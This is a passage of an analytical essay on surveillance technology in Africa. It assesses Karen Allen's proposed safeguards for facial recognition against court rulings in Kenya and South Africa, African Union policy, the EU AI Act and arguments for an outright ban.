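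Jili thinks the buyers' own motives explain much of the trade. He says governments want help with crime, terrorism and weak policing, and Chinese products are affordable and quick to install. He also notes that a government may acquire the tools for legitimate reasons and then use them to monitor protests. He does not think African governments choose freely among many good options. In DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), he warns that accounts of African agency can "romanticize African volition" if they ignore what limits it. For example, a government that can only afford the system that comes with a loan has few options to choose from.

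Kwet (2023), in *The City Surveillance State*, traces the safe city idea to American policing in the 1990s, so it is not originally Chinese either. New York began using CompStat, a computer system, in that decade to map crime and decide where to send officers. CompStat inspired "real time crime centers", which bring data from many sources into one police control room. If safe city equipment carries a norm that police should pool data and watch the city from a single room, American police forces helped establish that norm.

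Companies outside China also sell surveillance technology to African governments. The Institute of Development Studies' *African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), which covered digital surveillance in general in five countries, lists suppliers in the United States, Britain, the European Union and Israel alongside China. Israeli, South Korean and American firms also sell the kind of camera systems covered in the 2026 study, but Chinese companies supply and finance the vast majority. The South China Morning Post reports that Chinese companies had supplied all 11 countries in that study, which is less surprising given that the study was designed to map Chinese surveillance.

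China's dominance as a supplier affects debt, maintenance and access to data, whether or not it changes political norms. Jili, in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, counts 16 African governments that use Huawei surveillance technology in their everyday operations. These governments could depend on Huawei without sharing Beijing's view of the state.

Allen partly agrees with her critics. Her June 2022 article also blames "domestic elites who use the state" to make internet providers withhold access. She argues that shutdowns follow from how governments see the internet. Some treat it as an extension of the state and therefore something to control, and she cites shutdowns in Ethiopia, Togo, Guinea and Tanzania. She says South Africa, Ghana and Kenya are among the countries that broadly see the internet as a place for free expression, but accepts that governments may change position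 in a crisis or when an incumbent feels threatened. Nigeria, for instance, took Twitter offline.

An internet shutdown is a cruder tool than facial recognition cameras. It mainly requires a government willing to order internet providers to cut or slow the connection, and providers that obey. It also hurts everyone, including the government's supporters. Allen puts the cost to Africa in 2021 at around 30 billion rand, and notes that people can get round some restrictions with virtual private networks, which route their traffic through another location.

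Allen cites Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who expected governments to move from wholesale blackouts to more targeted measures. The Malian dossiers fit that prediction, but governments have not necessarily given up the older methods. Amnesty International's *Protest Under Attack* (2025) examined Mozambique's protests between October 2024 and January 2025 and found that access to online information had been impeded and that security forces had committed abuses. Amnesty asked the authorities and internet companies about its findings but had received no reply by publication.

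## What safeguards does Allen propose, and would they work?

Allen wants governments to audit facial recognition systems, assess their likely effects on people's rights before using them, and refrain from using them where legal protection is too weak. Kenya's courts have shown that a duty to carry out an assessment can stop a national project, at least for a while. Her proposals offer much less protection where the government controls the courts and the auditors.

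### The "testing ground" argument

Allen's safeguards follow from her warning that weakly regulated countries could become a "testing ground" for new technology. Pauwels and Allen repeated this concern in 2021, warning of "unbridled AI" if nobody held governments and companies to account.

Taken literally, the phrase means that suppliers choose African countries to try out products they could not yet sell under stricter laws. Good evidence would be a document recording that choice, an unfinished product that appeared in Africa first, or proof that a supplier used African faces to improve software for other markets. Allen comes closest to such evidence in her 2022 report, where she repeats a claim that vendors have access to Zimbabwe's data, but access alone doesn't show what the vendors did with it.

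The phrase can also mean just that governments install powerful systems before they have rules for them, which is much easier to show. The 2026 study of 11 countries found that none had assessed the risks to human rights beforehand. In *Protecting human rights amid the rise of artificial intelligence surveillance in Africa*, Mutuma (2025) counts at least 14 African states with smart policing or safe city schemes and argues that legal protection has not kept up.

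Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scanned people's irises and faces, comes closer to the literal meaning. *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, by CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, reports that Kenyans who signed up received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings. Within a week of launching there, the project had registered over 350,000 people. They were only a quarter of its customers worldwide, so Kenya was hardly a trial run, and the country already had a data protection law. The problem was slow enforcement, as Worldcoin began collecting data in May 2021 and the High Court declared this unlawful four years later.

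### What Allen recommends

In her July 2020 article for the Institute for Security Studies, Allen suggested regular audits of facial recognition databases, "context-specific algorithms" and stronger cybersecurity checks. She did not explain how an audit would work. At a minimum, auditors would need to find out whose faces are in a database, where the photos came from, how long the owner keeps them and who has searched the database. With a reliable record of searches, they could catch function creep, such as the use of student ID photos to identify protesters.

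Allen's case for local algorithms is less clear. She says they would help ensure that the database the police search reflects the local population. But that database is separate from the set of faces developers use to train the algorithm. If the training set has too few African faces, a more representative police database will not correct the resulting errors. A government would do better to test each product on local faces before buying it and use the results to set the match threshold.

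Cybersecurity checks would make theft harder, but they would not stop officials from misusing data they are allowed to see.

In April 2021, Allen added that algorithms "need to be open to inspection", possibly with incentives and sanctions to encourage ethical technology. Inspectors would need a legal right to demand information. When Kwet studied Johannesburg's surveillance systems for the South African Institute of International Affairs, Huawei did not answer his emails, IBM withheld the details of its project, and South Africa's state research council refused to discuss its policing software.

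Allen's most far-reaching proposals are in her op-ed with Pauwels, which calls for a "do-no-harm" norm against deploying AI, biometrics and behavioural surveillance where human rights safeguards or accountability are inadequate. Impact assessments would weigh the benefits of collecting data against the harm to people's security and rights. Other mechanisms would audit algorithms and track new capabilities. The assessments have to happen before a government borrows the money and installs the cameras, because afterwards it has a strong reason to approve them.

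In June 2022 Allen proposed that African states take common positions in UN talks on information technology and international security. She doubted that all 55 would agree, so she suggested starting with states that share views on democracy and access to information. A common position could give them more influence over international rules, but it would do little to stop a police force from searching footage from its own cameras. By her account, many African governments also favour state control of the internet.

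Allen's December 2024 article for the Institute for Security Studies called for "realistic and achievable" local rules on AI in South Africa, and endorsed transparency, accountability and human oversight. Transparency would include telling people what data the government collects and why. Human oversight is a weaker safeguard for facial recognition than it sounds, because an officer who merely confirms the software's match adds little protection.

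By October 2026 Allen was writing for the Institute for Security Studies about threat intelligence, or information about attackers and their methods. She wants companies and governments to share it so that one victim's experience can protect others. In South Africa, banks and government bodies may do this informally, but a state coordination centre promised a decade ago "has not materialised". Sharing could help prevent another breach like the one in North Africa, though it would not have protected Malians from their own government.

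### South Africa

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA) governs how public and private bodies collect, store and use personal data. Allen thought in 2020 that it would almost certainly outlaw harvesting data that people had made public for one purpose and selling it for another. It may restrict street cameras much less. Kwet quotes a preliminary assessment by Collen Weapond, a leading POPIA regulator, that "there is no reasonable expectation of privacy in public places". Weapond considered surveillance lawful if it protected the safety of the people on camera, which almost any safe city project could claim to do.

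The Cybercrimes Bill that Allen described as pending in July 2020 is now the Cybercrimes Act. It deals with offences such as unlawful access to data, so it is more useful against hackers than against police who search their own database too freely.

Hlengiwe Dube examined the wider legal position in *Regulation of Digital Surveillance and the Impact on Civil Society in Africa* (2025), a study for the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), which works on laws affecting civil society. ICNL's summary describes a "strong legal framework" undermined by weak oversight, but Dube (2025) is more critical of the law itself. She finds no comprehensive rules for CCTV and no clear rules for facial recognition, although Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, has deployed nearly 7,000 cameras with facial recognition. She also notes that CCTV lacks privacy impact assessments.

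Dube recommends regular audits, context-specific algorithms and robust cybersecurity. These recommendations match Allen's from 2020 so closely that they should not count as independent support for hers.

The courts have been a stronger check on phone and internet surveillance. In 2021 the Constitutional Court found parts of South Africa's interception law unconstitutional, in a case brought by the amaBhungane Centre for Investigative Journalism. Among other faults, the law did not require the state to tell people afterwards that it had intercepted their communications. The judgment did not set rules for cameras. Dube said the law was still being amended in August 2025.

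South Africa has made little progress on the AI rules that Allen called urgent in 2024. According to the government news agency's *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (SAnews, 2026), the government published a draft national policy for comment on 10 April 2026, and communications minister Solly Malatsi announced its withdrawal on 26 April because the reference list contained fictitious sources. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) attributes the false references to AI and reports that the formal withdrawal followed in June.

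The government then changed its approach. In July, van Rooyen reported in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (2026) that the government would issue guidelines and leave individual sectors to write their own AI strategies. If policing is one of those sectors, the institutions that use facial recognition could draft the rules for it. The new draft is due before cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only afterwards, according to van Rooyen's October report, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026). The document will be a policy, so Parliament would still have to pass any new law.

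### Kenya

Kenya is a better test of Allen's proposals because its Data Protection Act of 2019 requires impact assessments and campaigners have gone to court to enforce it. The main dispute was over Huduma Namba, the ID scheme whose central database had worried Allen in July 2020.

By the time she wrote, the High Court had already halted the scheme. It ruled in January 2020 that the scheme could not continue until Kenya had an adequate legal framework for it (Cullen, 2020, *High Court of Kenya suspends implementation of biometric ID system*). This was close to the do-no-harm norm that Pauwels and Allen proposed the following year. The ruling allowed the government to continue once it had enacted the framework, and the interior ministry released draft regulations, which CIPIT's *The Draft Registration of Persons (NIIMS) Regulations 2020* reviews.

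The government then issued cards without the required assessment. In October 2021, in *Republic v Joe Mucheru*, the High Court of Kenya quashed the decision to roll them out. Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID ruled illegal until data protection impact assessment completed* reports that the state had by then spent 10 billion shillings, about $90 million, and issued more than 10 million cards. The Court of Appeal later refused to suspend the ruling. An assessment before the rollout could have identified problems while they were still cheap to fix.

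The successor scheme, Maisha Namba, combines a chip card and digital ID with a national population register. The High Court paused it too, again over a missing assessment, according to Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba*. Diarra (2026) reports in *Kenya's Maisha Namba Digital ID Reaches 1.7 Million Cards* that the halt ended in August 2024 and that the rollout was continuing in July 2026 despite objections over data protection.

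Kenya's law can therefore delay a biometric project and force the government to answer for it. But it has not stopped the move towards a central database, and even after the first defeat, officials launched the next scheme without first completing the assessment. The police cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa were installed several years before the Data Protection Act existed, so they were not subject to the check later applied to the ID cards.

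### The African Union

Research ICT Africa's *Governance beyond ethics* (2026) regards the African Union's Data Policy Framework and Continental AI Strategy as strong foundations, but finds that the harder problem is putting such policies into practice and enforcing them. The Malabo Convention, the Union's treaty on cybersecurity and data protection, came into force in 2023 but binds only the states that have ratified it.

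Dube (2026), in *Governing AI-enabled surveillance in Africa*, finds that people who believe a government has watched them unlawfully have no independent body with clear jurisdiction over their complaints, and lists regional oversight among the areas that need reform. Allen's proposal for common positions at the UN would not fill this gap. A regional body that could hear individual cases would be more useful, provided governments obeyed it.

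### Objections to regulation

Jili warns that new laws can make matters worse. In 2026 he said, in comments summarised by CMS, that governments often legitimise surveillance through legislation that criminalises ordinary citizens. His earlier *Africa: Regulate Surveillance Technologies and Personal Data* (Jili, 2022) urged governments to "legislate locally" against abuses. The two positions are compatible because a law can either limit or authorise what the police do.

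Recent legislation in South Africa and Kenya illustrates the danger. Dube found that a 2023 South African intelligence bill, introduced partly in response to the Constitutional Court's ruling, contained vague clauses that could expand surveillance. Kenya passed a cybercrime amendment in 2025 that let a state committee block websites without court approval. But the High Court struck down that power in 2026, allAfrica reports.

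Allen could reply that she wants laws that restrict the state, and that in 2021 she warned of "securitising legislation". Her do-no-harm norm would also rule out a system whose only safeguard was a law permitting it. This reply works in Kenya, where a court can overrule the government. It is much weaker under military rule, because the government itself has to apply the norm meant to restrain it. Lenders and exporters could insist on safeguards before supplying equipment, but Allen does not say who would impose the sanctions she mentions.

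Audits have a similar weakness when the auditor depends on the government for money, appointments or access. Even a critical audit may change little, as South Africa's experience suggests. A ministerial commission that sat from 2006 to 2008 found that the country's communications interception centre was carrying out unlawful mass surveillance, and criticised the official watchdog as ineffective. The Constitutional Court did not rule against bulk surveillance until 2021, after journalists sued.

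Kenya's Worldcoin case raises doubts about regulators too. The data protection commissioner was among the respondents, and the court quashed approvals that had allowed the company to process personal data, according to allAfrica. Much of the enforcement came from outside the state. The Katiba Institute, a constitutional law group, brought the Worldcoin case and took part in the Huduma card and Maisha Namba challenges.

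Allen calls for inspection but does not discuss who should appoint the inspectors or what happens if a government ignores them. Her best answer would be to require auditors to publish their findings and to let outside groups use them in court. *Democratising spy watching* (Duncan and Munoriyarwa, 2026) collects cases from Southern Africa in which the public tried to oversee digital surveillance. Some attempts succeeded, some failed, and several had mixed results. Outside pressure can help, but it cannot replace courts that the police will obey.

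If better algorithms make fewer mistakes with African faces, the police will stop fewer innocent people, but they will also find more of the protesters they are looking for. Dube similarly argues that improvements in accuracy and real-time processing increase the risk of surveillance where regulation is inadequate.

This objection is strong against Allen's 2020 list, which includes measures to make facial recognition fairer and more secure but doesn't explicitly limit its use. Her 2021 op-ed largely answers it, because there she first considers whether a government should deploy the system at all. Accuracy tests make sense once a court or legislature has judged a use acceptable.

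### Conditions or a ban

Allen's 2024 article made European law sound closer to a complete ban than it is. She wrote that from February 2025 the EU would ban "using AI systems for biometric identification in public places". The ban in the EU's AI Act covers real-time identification by law enforcement, with exceptions. Police may use the technology to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They normally need a rights assessment and approval from a judge or an independent authority.

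The Act regulates later searches of recorded footage but does not ban them outright. This matters for protesters because the police may want to identify them after a march. Her summary also overstated the ban on predicting crime, which applies when a prediction about a person rests solely on profiling or personality traits. European law is fairly close to her approach, since it permits some uses under conditions.

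Kwet wants to go much further in Johannesburg. He proposes abolishing the control rooms that combine surveillance data, banning most video analysis in public places, and preventing cities from connecting private cameras to their own networks. Residents could decide on limited exceptions. He argues mainly that a city can lift legal limits after a crisis or a change of government, and the cameras will already be there. Johannesburg officials told him that they envisaged using facial recognition to police undocumented people and video analysis to police protests over public services. They also admitted that they had no studies showing that the cameras reduced crime.

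A ban is easier to enforce, because inspectors can check whether a control room exists more easily than they can review every search made inside it. A later government could repeal the ban, but it would have to find the money to rebuild the system. A ban would also prevent legitimate uses, such as finding an abducted child. Mutuma's view is closer to Allen's, since he thinks the benefits of AI surveillance outweigh its drawbacks if governments address the concerns it raises. Kwet's proposals also do little about ID databases or phone records, where Allen's assessments and audits could still be useful.

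On street cameras, Allen and Kwet differ less in practice than they first appear to. Allen's do-no-harm norm would require the governments in the 2026 study to stop installing new systems until they had proper safeguards, after which they could resume. But her norm concerns deployment, and she does not say whether the police should switch off the thousands of cameras they already have.
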